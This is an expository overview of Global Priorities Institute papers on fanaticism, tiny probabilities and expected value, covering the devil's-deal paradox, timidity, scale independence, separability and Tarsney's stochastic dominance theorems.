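# The Global Priorities Institute's papers on fanaticism, tiny probabilities and expected value

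## The problem of tiny probabilities and the three ways out

In decision theory and ethics, fanaticism is the thesis that a tiny chance of an enormous good can be better than a certain good, no matter how tiny the chance or how large the certain good. Donors and governments face a milder version of this choice when they weigh dependable aid against a project that is unlikely to succeed but would do far more good if it did.

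Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* opens with a donor who has $2,000 to give to one of two charities. One distributes bednets against malaria and would certainly prevent one death with the money. The other does speculative research on computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be everywhere in the far future of the universe. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably does not, positronium computers could run blissful minds forever, and there is a tiny chance that this donation would make the difference, leading to infinitely many good lives. Suppose the chance is 1 in 10^100, where 10^100 is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Wilkinson calls the case Dyson's Wager, after the physicist Freeman Dyson, who first proposed using positronium this way.

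The Global Priorities Institute, which operated at the University of Oxford from 2018 to July 2025, issued several working papers on choices like this one. The main ones are Tarsney's *Exceeding expectations* (2020), Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* (2020), Beckstead and Thomas's *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2020) and Russell's *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (2021). Arguments for fanaticism are central to all but Tarsney's paper, though only Wilkinson firmly endorses it.

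### Prospects, value and utility

A prospect is a list of the outcomes an option might have, each with its probability. Its expected value is the sum of the values of those outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Infinite values raise separate problems, so suppose that the positronium research offers a 1 in 10^100 chance of a finite number of good lives, 10^103. Its expected value is then 1,000 lives, against one life for the bednets. According to expected value theory, one prospect is better than another exactly when its expected value is higher. The research is therefore better, even though a donor who funds it will almost certainly achieve nothing and let someone die whom the bednets would have saved.

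That calculation assumes totalism, the view that an outcome's value is the sum of the value in all the lives that ever exist, with no upper limit. Wilkinson assumes totalism throughout but points out that most rival theories face similar cases. For example, if the average value of lives is what matters, a single extremely long life can replace the 10^103 lives.

Utility is distinct from value. Expected utility theory assigns each outcome a number, its utility, based on the outcome's value, and compares prospects by their expected utility. Better outcomes must get higher utility, but utility need not rise in proportion to value, so the second billion lives may add less utility than the first. Utility is bounded if it never passes a fixed ceiling. A totalist can therefore hold that value has no limit and still use a bounded utility function to compare risky prospects.

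Fanaticism is the claim that, for any probability ε above zero and any finite value v, there is some finite value V such that getting V with probability ε, and 0 otherwise, is better than getting v for sure. Expected value theory and totalism together imply it, since any V greater than v/ε is large enough. But one can accept fanaticism and reject expected value theory, so it makes sense to look for arguments for fanaticism that rest on weaker assumptions. The 0 marks only the bottom of a scale. It may stand for a world full of happy people, provided the differences between the outcomes have the right proportions.

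The papers often rely on stochastic dominance, a principle weaker than expected value theory. One prospect stochastically dominates another, and is therefore better, if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. In Wilkinson's example, the first prospect gives value 1 with probability 1/2, and 0 otherwise. The second gives value 2 with probability 1/3, value 1 with probability 1/3, and 0 otherwise. The second dominates because it has a 2/3 chance of reaching at least 1, against 1/2, and a 1/3 chance of reaching 2, against none. Almost everyone would agree that it is better. Tarsney bases a whole decision theory on the principle, even though it doesn't rank the bednets against the research, since the bednets are more likely to reach a value of one life and the research is more likely to reach anything higher.

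### The devil's deals

In Beckstead and Thomas's paradox, God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 happy years with probability 0.999. If that ticket fails, the person dies that night. The person accepts, and the devil then offers 100 years with probability 0.999 × 0.999. Each further trade multiplies the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999.

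| Trades made | Happy years on the ticket | Probability that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.997 |
| 693 | 10^693 | just under 0.5 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | below 1 in 10^21 |

Each trade looks excellent and has the same terms as the last, but someone who makes all 50,000 gives up a guaranteed year of life for near-certain death that night.

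The problem remains even if a person would tire of living long before 10^693 years were up. In *Summary*, the institute's plain-language account of the paper, Francis changes the example so that each ticket saves ten times as many lives instead of granting ten times as many years. Boredom is then irrelevant, and it seems plainly better to take the next ticket, however many one already holds.

The numbers 10 and 0.999 are not essential either. A theory is timid if, however small a cut in probability we choose, there are cases where no increase in the payoff makes up for a cut of that size. If a theory is not timid, there is some size of cut, say 0.1 per cent, for which a big enough increase in the payoff always compensates. We can then start with any guaranteed payoff x, cut its probability by 0.1 per cent, and raise the payoff until the new prospect is better. Repeating this about 27,600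 times brings the probability from 1 down to one in a trillion, and some finite number of repetitions brings it as low as we like.

Each prospect in this series is better than the one before. If betterness is transitive (whenever A is better than B, and B is better than C, A is better than C), then the last prospect is better than the first, so a one-in-a-trillion chance of some vast payoff is better than getting x for certain. The same argument works for any x and any probability above zero, however small. This general conclusion is fanaticism, which Beckstead and Thomas call "recklessness". Every theory is therefore fanatical, timid or non-transitive.

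Beckstead and Thomas define timidity so that a theory can't avoid it by allowing only smaller and smaller cuts, with the probability approaching a floor but never going below it. Once the probability is close enough to that floor, one slight cut reaches it and another goes below it. A theory that forbids either cut is timid, because forbidding a single slight cut anywhere in the series is enough.

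Wilkinson's "continuum argument", which Wilkinson credits to Beckstead, has the same form. It starts with saving one stranger for sure, moves to saving 10^10 strangers with probability 0.999999, then to saving far more with probability 0.999999 squared, and so on to ever lower probabilities. Besides transitivity, it needs what Wilkinson calls Minimal Tradeoffs, the premise that for some number r below 1, a big enough increase in the payoff always outweighs multiplying its probability by r. Wilkinson concedes that an opponent may deny this premise and think little is lost by doing so. The argument therefore doesn't settle whether to accept its conclusion or reject one of its premises.

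Beckstead and Thomas mostly leave discussion of transitivity to the existing literature, especially the work of the philosopher Larry Temkin. They are not inclined to reject transitivity, but they grant that someone who finds both fanaticism and timidity intolerable may reasonably become more confident that betterness is not transitive.

### How a theory comes to be timid

The simplest way out is to put a ceiling on utility. Suppose that x happy years have utility x/(x + 100), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. The ticket for 100,000 years then has an expected utility of about 0.9940, and the next one, for a million years, about 0.9939, so an agent with this utility function stops after five trades. In general, once a payoff has more than 99.9 per cent of the maximum utility, no increase in the payoff can compensate for a 0.1 per cent cut in its probability. Under expected utility theory,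 a ranking is fanatical if utility has no ceiling and timid if it has one.

Economists would describe such an agent as risk-averse, but ordinary risk aversion isn't enough to make an agent timid. If utility is the logarithm of the payoff, each extra year adds less than the last, so the agent prefers a guaranteed number of years to a gamble with the same expected number. But the logarithm has no upper bound, so the agent will still accept a tiny chance of a large enough prize, though the prize must be much larger than it would be without risk aversion.

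Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory, another popular account of risk, does not by itself prevent fanaticism. It represents attitudes to risk with a separate function r that transforms probabilities, so that getting y with probability p, and nothing otherwise, is worth r(p) × u(y). A cautious agent might have r(p) = p², which turns a probability of one in a million into a weight of one in a trillion. That weight is still above zero, so if u is unbounded, some y will make the product as large as one wants, and the agent is still fanatical. To avoid this, r would have to be zero for small probabilities, which amounts to ignoring them.

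The remaining strategy, small-probability discounting, is to ignore tiny probabilities. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, traces it to a letter that the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli wrote in 1714. Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton are recent defenders. The crude form drops every outcome whose probability is below a threshold. This fails if a random process could give a person any length of life between zero and one year, because each exact length has probability zero and the rule drops them all. Its results also depend on how finely one describes the outcomes, since "ten happy years" covers countless slightly different decades, each very improbable.

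Beckstead and Thomas repair the idea by discounting the extreme ends of a prospect instead. They set a threshold, say one in a million. A payoff is in the upper tail if the chance of doing at least that well is below the threshold, and in the lower tail if the chance of doing that badly or worse is below it. They then rank prospects by their expected value given that the payoff is in neither tail, and use the tails only to break ties. With this threshold, the dying person accepts 13,808 of the devil's trades and refuses the next, which would lower the chance of success below one in a million.

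### What timidity costs

Suppose a person has bounded utility, and 10^10 extra years of happy life would already bring them very close to the upper bound. Someone tosses a fair coin. On option A, heads brings 10^10 happy years and tails an hour of misery. On option B, heads brings 10^80 happy years and tails an hour and one second of misery. The extra happy years in B add almost no utility, and we can easily specify the case so that they add less than the extra second of misery takes away. A is then better than B. Since each outcome has a probability of one half, this result can't be defended on the grounds that bounded utility was designed only to deal with tiny probabilities.

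Tail discounting gives the sensible answer about the coin because a probability of one half is far from its threshold. Near the threshold, however, it implies that a chance of creating 10^80 lives, with a probability a trillionth of a percent below the threshold, is no better than a chance of creating a single life with a probability two trillionths of a percent higher. Making the threshold vague might soften the jump, but somewhere around there a tiny difference in probability must still outweigh any number of lives.

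Defenders of timidity may reply that the refused trades all put something very valuable at risk, so caution is natural. Beckstead and Thomas respond with a raffle that saves 1,000 lives if the golden ticket comes up, which has a probability of 0.1. In a second version, the golden ticket saves 10,000 lives, but one time in a hundred its mechanism fails and it saves only 999. This is surely better. A third version saves 100,000 lives, or 998 on failure. After a thousand such steps, the raffle saves 10^1003 lives with probability 0.099 and nobody on failure. Yet a timid theory may hold that this is no better than saving 1,000 lives with probability 0.1, and every timid theory faces some case like this. The changes never put more than 1,000 lives at risk, and the probability of failure is only one in a thousand.

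Even timid theories can require people to bet on long shots. Someone who discounts probabilities below 0.00001 must still give up any finite good for a 0.000011 chance of some greater one, which is hardly less fanatical. Bounded utility leads to stranger bets. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians report an equally happy past but cannot quite rule out that some earlier generation faked the records to hide its horrors. The utopia can choose a policy that would modestly benefit everyone alive if the records are true, or one that would similarly benefit a few people only if the records are false. If the past was good, the world's value is already near the upper bound and the benefits to everyone add almost nothing, so bounded utility can favor the policy that helps only if the records were faked.

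Tarsney makes a related point about cases where the world has a good chance of turning out excellently. A sure improvement will then most likely add little utility, because bounded utility is nearly flat close to its ceiling. A person with bounded utility may therefore give up the improvement to move a tiny amount of probability from a mediocre outcome to an excellent one, which is the kind of preference the ceiling was supposed to prevent.

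Timid rankings can also depend on lives in distant galaxies that the choice does not affect. In *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, Kosonen (2022) shows that bounded theories that add up well-being across people sometimes favour prospects that are better for nobody and worse for some. Kosonen also finds that people who discount small probabilities are vulnerable to money pumps, in which a series of choices, each acceptable to them, ends in a sure loss.

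### What fanaticism costs

The first problem for fanatics is the St Petersburg gamble, in which someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and a first heads on toss n yields 2^n units of value. The chance of that outcome is 1/2^n, so each possible toss adds 1 to the expected value, which is therefore infinite. Someone who ranks options by expected value must then prefer the gamble to any finite amount of value, including every amount it can yield. Given two independent gambles of this kind, they would give up whatever they won on one to play the other, even though the two are exactly alike.

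Rejecting expected value theory while keeping fanaticism doesn't avoid this problem, because Beckstead and Thomas construct a similar gamble from fanaticism itself. Take any payoff x₀. Fanaticism implies that there is a payoff x₁ such that a 1/2 chance of x₁ is better than getting x₀ for sure, a payoff x₂ such that a 1/4 chance of x₂ is better than getting x₁ for sure, a payoff x₃ such that a 1/8 chance of x₃ is better than getting x₂ for sure, and so on without end. The generalised St Petersburg gamble pays x₁ with probability 1/2, x₂ with probability 1/4, x₃ with probability 1/8, and so on.

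The whole gamble does at least as well as a 1/4 chance of x₂ and nothing otherwise, however things turn out, so it is at least as good. That chance is better than getting x₁ for certain, so the gamble is too. The same reasoning works at every step and shows, without using expected values, that the gamble is better than each of its own outcomes.

This conflicts with what Beckstead and Thomas call prospect-outcome dominance, the principle that a prospect better than every possible outcome of another is better than that other prospect. Here it would make the gamble better than itself. The fanatic must reject either this principle or the one used to compare the gamble with the bare chance, namely that a prospect which does at least as well whatever happens is at least as good. The fanatic is more likely to reject prospect-outcome dominance, which Beckstead and Thomas find slightly less compelling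 and which an expected value maximiser needs to suspend only for gambles with infinitely many possible payoffs.

That concession does not help with infinite payoffs. Let x be any finite good and p any probability above zero. Fanaticism implies that, for some finite good y, a probability p of getting y is better than getting x for sure. A probability p of an infinite payoff is at least as good as a probability p of y. So any chance of an infinite payoff is better than getting any finite good for sure. Beckstead and Thomas call this infinity obsession, and it is why a fanatic about finite cases would also favor the research in the original Dyson's Wager.

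They imagine that our descendants have reached the limits of technology and are nearly certain, correctly, that infinite value is unattainable. If these descendants were obsessed with infinite value, they would probably put almost everything into searching for it and leave an achievable utopia unbuilt. Even when fanatics act as others do, their reasons would be odd. Their main reason not to smoke would be that a longer life gives more time for someone to discover how to make it infinitely good, and avoiding lung cancer would be a minor consideration.

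Uncertainty about which theory of value is true may make it hard to stay timid. Many philosophers think a person should treat this uncertainty like any other and maximise expected utility. Suppose that each theory the person takes seriously has its own utility function, and that the person never goes against a ranking that all the theories share. A theorem of the economist John Harsanyi then implies that the person's own utility function is a weighted sum of the others, with every weight above zero. If any of those functions has no upper bound, the sum has none either, so even a slight belief in fanaticism makes the person fanatical. Beckstead and Thomas leave it open whether this is a reason to be fanatical or a reason to treat moral uncertainty differently, and the second seems at least as natural.

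### Intuition, and declining to answer

Most people object to fanaticism simply because it sounds absurd. Hardly anyone would give up a long and happy life for a one-in-10^100 chance of a better one and instant death otherwise, no matter how good the better life was.

Wilkinson replies that people are bad at judging small probabilities. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance. In another, many respondents thought an operation with a 1 per cent risk of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. In a third, subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1 per cent chance of catastrophic loss. If people round 1 per cent down to zero, their feelings about 1 in 10^100 are poor evidence. Beckstead and Thomas add that nobody can really grasp payoffs this large, and that in real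 life such an offer would make anyone suspect a trick.

The reply weakens the intuition without removing it, since a person can attend carefully to the stated odds and still recoil. It also weakens the opposing intuition that trade 40,000 is as worthwhile as trade 1. That intuition depends on comparing 10^39,999 years with 10^40,000, and there is no reason to trust intuition more there. If both intuitions are suspect, the choice between the views depends mostly on their structural problems.

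In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2024) adds a fourth way out, which is to reject formal approaches for cases like these. He argues that a formal theory of choice is a model, that models fail outside the range they were built for, and that below some vaguely bounded level of probability a reasonable person may disregard what the model implies. Schwitzgebel would refuse the 50,000th ticket, but he will not say in advance where the trading should have stopped.

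Richard Chappell, another philosopher, objected in the comments that deciding informally makes no difference. Anyone disposed to accept or refuse each trade has a pattern of choices that is fanatical, timid or non-transitive, even without a formula behind it. Schwitzgebel answered that one need not have such a complete set of dispositions now, and that really meeting the devil would upset so many beliefs that no present policy would be much use. That is fair as advice to a person, but it is a weaker answer to the paradox than it appears, because Beckstead and Thomas's definition of timidity requires only failing to judge the richer ticket better, not judging it worse. Tarsney's preferred position, on which a reasonable person may have no preference either way between the sure thing and the long shot, is also timid by this definition, though it does not require judging the safer ticket better.

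## Two consistency tests: changing the scale and adding distant lives

Intuition is a poor guide to payoffs and probabilities this extreme, so two of the papers also test theories for consistency. Each test changes a seemingly irrelevant feature of a choice and checks whether an opponent of fanaticism can still rank the options as before. Wilkinson multiplies all the payoffs by the same number, and Beckstead and Thomas add lives in another galaxy.

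### Multiplying every payoff

According to the principle Wilkinson calls Scale Independence, if one prospect is at least as good as another, it remains so when we multiply every value in both by the same positive number. For example, if value 1 for certain is better than a 0.9 probability of value 2, then value 2 for certain is better than a 0.9 probability of value 4. He argues that opponents of fanaticism must either reject this principle or let an arbitrarily small difference in probability outweigh any difference in payoff.

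If fanaticism is false, there is some probability and some sure good such that no finite payoff at that probability is better than the sure good. Suppose the probability is one in a million and the sure good is saving 1,000 lives. Suppose also that a one-in-a-million chance of saving a trillion lives is better than saving one life for sure. Scale Independence implies that this ranking stays the same when both payoffs are multiplied by 1,000, so a one-in-a-million chance of saving a quadrillion lives is better than saving 1,000 for sure. This contradicts the first assumption, so if both assumptions hold, Scale Independence is false.

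The alternative is that a one-in-a-million chance of any payoff, however large, is never better than any sure good, however small. Then take a series of probabilities from 1 down to one in a million, spaced as closely as we like. The series must contain two neighbours such that no payoff at the lower probability is better than any positive payoff at the higher one. Otherwise, for every pair of neighbours, some payoff at the lower probability would be better than some positive payoff at the higher one. Scale Independence would let us rescale these payoffs so that each comparison started with the better option from the previous one. The comparisons would then lead from a small sure good to a better one-in-a-million chance, which we have ruled out.

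Wilkinson illustrates the result with four prospects. Here p is the lower of the two neighbouring probabilities and p⁺ is the higher.

| Prospect | Value if it pays | Probability that it pays |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 0 | 1 |
| L1 | 10^(10^10) | p |
| L2 | as small as we like, but above 0 | p⁺ |
| L3 | 10^(10^10) | p⁺ |

L1 and L3 differ only by a sliver of probability, yet L1 is no better than L2, which offers almost nothing. If every two prospects can be compared, L1 is worse than L2. So for someone who holds L3, losing nearly all of the payoff would be no worse than losing the sliver of probability. Since nobody can estimate probabilities with perfect precision, people would often be unable to tell whether an option was as good as L3 or as bad as L1.

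One objection is that fanatics are just as sensitive to small differences, because raising a probability from zero to 1 in 10^100 can transform their view of a prospect. Wilkinson replies that going from impossible to possible is a difference in kind. He adds that, for any payoff, there is generally some probability low enough for a fanatic to ignore, so fanatics never need unlimited precision.

Theories that ignore small probabilities satisfy Scale Independence but imply the jump between L1 and L3. Bounded utility has no such jump but violates Scale Independence. With the utility function x/(x + 100), one life for sure is worse than a 50 per cent chance of 10 lives, but 1,000 lives for sure are better than a 50 per cent chance of 10,000.

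Wilkinson gives two reasons to think this is a serious fault. According to totalism, every extra life of the same quality adds the same value, whereas a person's first dollar may be worth more to them than their hundredth. Totalism's scale of value, like the Celsius scale, also has no natural zero or unit. A theory that ranks prospects differently when the numbers are larger therefore relies on facts about value that aren't part of totalism.

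A defender of bounded utility can reply that equal value need not mean equal utility. The point about scales is harder to answer. Wilkinson grants that a totalist could adopt a scale with a fixed zero or unit, but finds this less simple and sees no independent reason for it. If all lives are equally good, however, counting them provides both a zero and a unit.

Logarithmic utility, which is fanatical, also violates Scale Independence. If utility is the logarithm of one plus the number of lives, a 60 per cent chance of 3 lives is better than one life for sure, but 100 lives for sure are better than a 60 per cent chance of 300. Many kinds of risk aversion therefore have this drawback, not only those that avoid fanaticism.

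### Lives in a distant galaxy

If utility depends on the total number of lives, it depends on lives that the choice can't affect. Beckstead and Thomas point out that if value has an upper bound, greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty could have only trivial value because many great things happened long ago in remote galaxies. Their main argument extends this objection to every timid theory.

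Suppose we can create happy lives in our own galaxy but can't affect any others. Whatever is happening elsewhere, a much higher chance of creating many more lives seems obviously better than a much lower chance of creating fewer. Now compare three prospects, where p is at least a trillion times q, and N is a trillion times n.

| Prospect | Lives with probability p | Lives with probability q | Lives otherwise |
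|---|---|---|---|
| A | n | 0 | 0 |
| B | n | n | 0 |
| C | n + N | 0 | 0 |

Option B creates n lives with probability p + q, and option C creates vastly more lives with a very slightly lower probability, p. A timid theory implies that C is no better than B in at least one case like this.

But suppose the n lives in row A are in another galaxy and nothing we do affects whether they exist. A is then what happens if we do nothing. Compared with A, option B adds n lives with probability q, while C adds N lives with probability p. So C adds a trillion times as many lives as B, with at least a trillion times the probability, yet the timid theory still implies that C is no better than B.

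Russell identifies two premises behind this argument. The first, More is Better, is that a much higher probability of many more lives is better than a much lower probability of fewer. The second, Separability, is that adding the same unaffected prospect to two others never changes their ranking. More is Better implies that a probability p of N lives nearby is better than a probability q of n lives. Separability implies that this is still true when we add the distant lives to both, so C is better than B. Timidity is therefore false, and fanaticism follows as in the devil's deals.

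Each of the devil's deals has this form if the tickets create lives instead of extending one. Someone with a ticket for n lives is offered 10n lives at 0.999 times the probability. If n of those lives would exist anyway, in another galaxy, whenever the new ticket would work, then the old ticket adds n lives nearby, and the new one is 999 times as likely to add 9n.

A defender of a timid theory could discount what happens far away, so that distant lives have less effect on the ranking. Beckstead and Thomas reply that good lives matter wherever they are, and that it is strange for a ranking to depend so heavily on unaffected lives even when those lives are close by.

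### Russell's bonus coin

Russell shows that Separability, though it seems hard to deny, conflicts with stochastic dominance if the number of happy lives is all that matters. Prospect W is a St Petersburg gamble that creates 2^n happy lives if the first heads comes on toss n. Prospects X and Y have the same probabilities but always create one life fewer (1, 3, 7, and so on). W stochastically dominates both, so it is better than either.

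These probabilities don't determine which tosses lead to which outcomes in X and Y, so Russell adds a bonus coin, which doesn't affect W. If the bonus coin lands heads, X creates one life, and Y creates twice as many lives as W, minus one. If it lands tails, X and Y swap outcomes. Both have the right probabilities. X, for example, has a 1/2 chance of one life from the bonus coin alone, a 1/4 chance of 3 lives, and a 1/8 chance of 7.

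| Bonus coin, then toss of first heads | Heads, 1 | Heads, 2 | Heads, 3 | Tails, 1 | Tails, 2 | Tails, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 2 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| X | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| Y | 3 | 7 | 15 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X + Y | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| W + W | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

A sum such as X + W puts one prospect in our galaxy and the other in a distant one. W is better than X, so by Separability W + W is better than X + W. W is also better than Y, so X + W is better than X + Y. Hence W + W is better than X + Y. But the last two rows of the table show that W + W and X + Y create the same number of lives whatever happens, so W + W would have to be better than a prospect with identical outcomes.

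This could not happen with finitely many outcomes, because the expected number of lives in W would then be higher than in X or Y, and W + W could not match X + Y in every case. Here all the expected numbers are infinite, so the match is possible. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane first proved the underlying result, and Zach Goodsell applied it to population ethics.

One could keep Separability by rejecting stochastic dominance, but Russell thinks this unpromising. Stochastic dominance follows from two simpler ideas: prospects with the same probabilities of the same outcomes are equally good, and a prospect that is sure to turn out better is better. Seidenfeld and his co-authors reject the first. In this example, rejecting it would mean that it matters morally whether we start counting tosses from the bonus coin or the next one, which is hard to believe. Rejecting the second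 would mean that a prospect could be better even though it was sure to turn out worse.

### Keeping Separability for finite cases

Beckstead and Thomas say in a footnote that modest violations of Separability might be acceptable, and that they object to the dramatic violations that timidity brings. Russell isn't sure what separates modest violations from dramatic ones. He argues that if the choice between W and X does depend on a lottery in another galaxy, we should be much less confident that the choice between B and C does not.

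Applying Separability only when the distant lives are independent of what happens nearby would exclude the bonus coin, which works by linking X and Y. But it would also exclude Beckstead and Thomas's own example, where the distant lives exist in exactly the cases in which C succeeds.

Russell considers another restriction, Simple Separability, which applies only to prospects with finitely many possible outcomes. It is consistent with stochastic dominance, and his proof that it leads to fanaticism doesn't need a long series of trades.

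| Lives | Probability 0.4 | Probability 0.3 | Probability 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure thing nearby | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gamble nearby | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Distant galaxy | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Sure thing + distant galaxy | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Gamble + distant galaxy | 3 | 1 | 2 |

With the distant lives included, both options are certain to give at least one life. The gamble has a 0.7 chance of at least two lives, compared with 0.6 for the sure thing, and a 0.4 chance of three, compared with 0.3, so it stochastically dominates the sure thing. By Simple Separability we can remove the distant lives, so a 0.4 chance of three lives is better than one life for sure. If we use a million columns for the distant lives instead of two, we can show in the same way that a one-in-a-million chance of 1,000,001 lives is better than one life for sure.

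This is a powerful argument if Simple Separability is true, but Russell doubts that we have a good reason to believe it. The usual reason for Separability is that whatever is the same in both options doesn't matter to the choice. That reason applies equally to prospects with infinitely many outcomes, where the principle fails.

In *Saving Fanaticism*, Kowalczyk answers a similar worry about a different argument for fanaticism by comparing the problem to a puzzle of Galileo's. There seem to be fewer square numbers than whole numbers, because many whole numbers are not squares. Yet we can pair every whole number with its square, which suggests that there are equally many. Both ways of comparing sizes work for finite collections, and their conflict over infinite collections is no reason to distrust them for finite ones. Kowalczyk suggests that "better" may likewise have several equally good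 extensions to infinite cases, all of which agree about finite cases and about fanaticism. If so, we don't have to choose arbitrarily which principle to restrict.

This is a good reply to the charge of arbitrariness, but the comparison is less helpful for Separability. Galileo's two principles can't both hold for infinite collections, whereas Separability and stochastic dominance can both hold without restriction, provided we give up the assumption that only the number of lives matters.

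### Giving up compensation

Russell replaces that assumption with a weaker one, which he calls Compensation. Under Compensation, some improvement far away would exactly make up for losing everything good nearby, and vice versa. Anyone who cares only about the total number of lives accepts this, because ten lives here and ten there are as good as twenty there.

Russell proves that Compensation, Simple Separability and stochastic dominance together imply fanaticism. He also proves that Compensation, full Separability and stochastic dominance are jointly inconsistent. Anyone who keeps full Separability and stochastic dominance must therefore reject Compensation.

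His model for such a view gives nearby lives one bounded utility function and distant lives another, adds the two, and ranks prospects by expected total utility. For example, let x nearby lives and y distant lives have total utility x/(x + 100) + y/(y + 100). With 100 lives in each place, the total is 1. If the nearby lives disappear, no number of distant lives can bring the total back to 1, because distant utility stays below 1.

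Separability holds because the distant part contributes the same expected utility to both options and cancels out. The bonus coin no longer causes a problem either, because two lives in each galaxy are not exactly as good as one life here and three there. The model is not fanatical because total utility is bounded and never reaches 2.

The distant-galaxy argument also fails if we accept the model. Under the model, C is better than B when n of the lives are far away. But we can't infer that C would be better if all the lives were nearby, because moving lives from one galaxy to another changes their utility.

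It is strange for a theory of value to imply that once a galaxy has enough happy people, adding any number of others there can't make up for a large loss elsewhere. Within each galaxy, how much it matters to help some people can still depend on how many unaffected people nearby are already doing well, so Beckstead and Thomas's objection to timidity applies to those lives too.

It is also unclear how to extend the model beyond two places. If each galaxy had its own utility function with the same upper bound, and there could be any number of galaxies, total utility would be unbounded and fanaticism would return. To avoid this, the bounds would have to shrink from one galaxy to the next, and equally happy populations would then count for less in some galaxies than in others.

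Russell reports, without giving the proof, that full Separability, stochastic dominance and a few further assumptions together imply that fanaticism is false. Only a restricted version of Separability therefore supports fanaticism, and Russell is not confident in either that version or the theories that keep full Separability.

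## Uncertainty about the rest of the world: Tarsney, Wilkinson and Russell

In the separability arguments, the same events determine whether the distant lives exist and how the nearby gamble turns out. Tarsney studies a more ordinary kind of background uncertainty, in which the amount of value elsewhere is independent of both the choice and its result. If this uncertainty is wide enough, a risky option that doesn't stochastically dominate a safe one by itself can dominate it once we add the background value to both.

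### A 1 per cent chance of 10,000

Suppose a safe option gives value 1 for certain, and a risky one gives value 10,000 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise. Neither option dominates the other, as with the bednets and the positronium research.

Now suppose that the value of everything else in the world follows a Cauchy distribution centred on zero. This is a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails, so extreme values are far more likely than under a normal distribution. Half of its probability lies within a distance of the centre called its scale. At scale 100, the two options have these chances of bringing the world's total value to various levels:

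| Total value of at least | Safe option | Risky option |
|---|---|---|
| −1,000 | 0.9683 | 0.9686 |
| −100 | 0.7516 | 0.7525 |
| 0 | 0.5032 | 0.5050 |
| 100 | 0.2516 | 0.2575 |
| 1,000 | 0.0318 | 0.0414 |

The risky option is more likely to reach these levels and every other, so it dominates. For example, the safe option helps to reach a total of 0 only if the background falls short of 0 by no more than 1, which has a probability of about 0.0032. The risky option helps if it pays off and the background falls short by no more than 10,000, which has a probability of about 0.01 × 0.497, or 0.0050. The safe option's small gain makes a difference only when the background falls within a narrow range, which is improbable when the background is widely spread.

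At scale 10, the background is much more likely to fall just short of 0. The chance of a total of at least 0 is then about 0.532 with the safe option and 0.505 with the risky one, so the risky option does not dominate. Wilkinson cites a result that, with a Cauchy background, the risky option dominates if the scale is at least the sure value divided by the probability of the prize and the prize is large enough. Here that threshold is 1/0.01, or 100. The condition is not necessary, and a scale of 75 is also enough in this example.

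If the background were normally distributed, the risky option could not dominate, however wide the background was. Nearly all the probability below a very low total would lie just below it, so the safe option would raise the outcome to that total in almost all of those cases and the risky option in only 1 per cent of them. Tarsney's results therefore concern backgrounds with heavier tails, which shrink no faster than exponentially.

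### Tarsney's two theorems

Tarsney's Sufficiency Theorem compares the upside and downside of choosing a risky option over its rival. Both are sums of the differences between the two options' chances of reaching each level of payoff. The upside covers the levels the risky option is more likely to reach, and the downside covers the levels its rival is more likely to reach. In the example, the upside is 0.01 × 9,999, or about 100, and the downside is 0.99 × 1, so the ratio of upside to downside is about 101.

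According to the theorem, the risky option dominates if this ratio is greater than the largest factor by which the background's probability density can change between two points no further apart than the best and worst payoffs. This factor measures how steep the background distribution is. In the example, the test guarantees dominance only at scales above about 1,000, although a scale of 100 is enough.

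The theorem matters because it implies that, between options with finitely many payoffs, the one with the higher expected value dominates if the background is heavy-tailed and wide enough. Stretching such a background brings the factor down towards 1, and the ratio is above 1 whenever the risky option has the higher expected value.

By contrast, the Necessity Theorem shows that, for any given background and sure gain, a gamble with a low enough probability of winning does not dominate the sure gain, however large the prize. At scale 100, for example, a gamble with less than a 0.3 per cent chance of winning never dominates a sure gain of 1.

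Tarsney illustrates both effects with a gamble that has a 0.5 chance of causing one death. The agent is 95 per cent confident that the background value lies within a range of 1,000 lives. If the gamble might also save two lives, it has a higher expected value than doing nothing when the chance of saving them is above 0.25, and it dominates doing nothing when that chance is above about 0.2523. If it might save 2,000 lives instead, it has the higher expected value when the chance is above 0.00025 but dominates only above about 0.003, a threshold more than ten times as high.

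### Dominance as the only requirement

Tarsney concludes that stochastic dominance may be the only requirement of rational choice. On this theory, an option is permissible exactly when no available alternative stochastically dominates it. When uncertainty about the rest of the world is great enough, the theory agrees closely with expected value theory about ordinary risks, but it lets people refuse gambles with a small enough chance of success.

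Tarsney's theory also handles St Petersburg gambles better than expected value theory does. Without background uncertainty, it permits a person to take 100 units for certain instead of the gamble, which expected value theory forbids. If another gamble pays one unit more in every case, Tarsney's theory forbids choosing the original, while expected value theory permits it because both expected values are infinite. With heavy-tailed background uncertainty, Tarsney's theory requires a person to prefer the gamble to small enough sure amounts, and to larger ones as the background uncertainty widens. But for any given background, they may still prefer some finite sure amounts to the gamble.

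The obvious objection is that the theory leaves too many options unranked. Russell calls this "rampant incomparability". Tarsney relies on background uncertainty to supply the missing rankings, so someone who knew exactly how much value the rest of the world contained would be free to choose a 0.51 chance of saving 10 lives over a 0.5 chance of saving 1,000. Russell also calls Tarsney's rejection of fanaticism "half-hearted", because the theory ranks the long shot neither above nor below the sure thing. This complaint is easier to dismiss, since Tarsney set out to show that people may decline long shots, not that they must.

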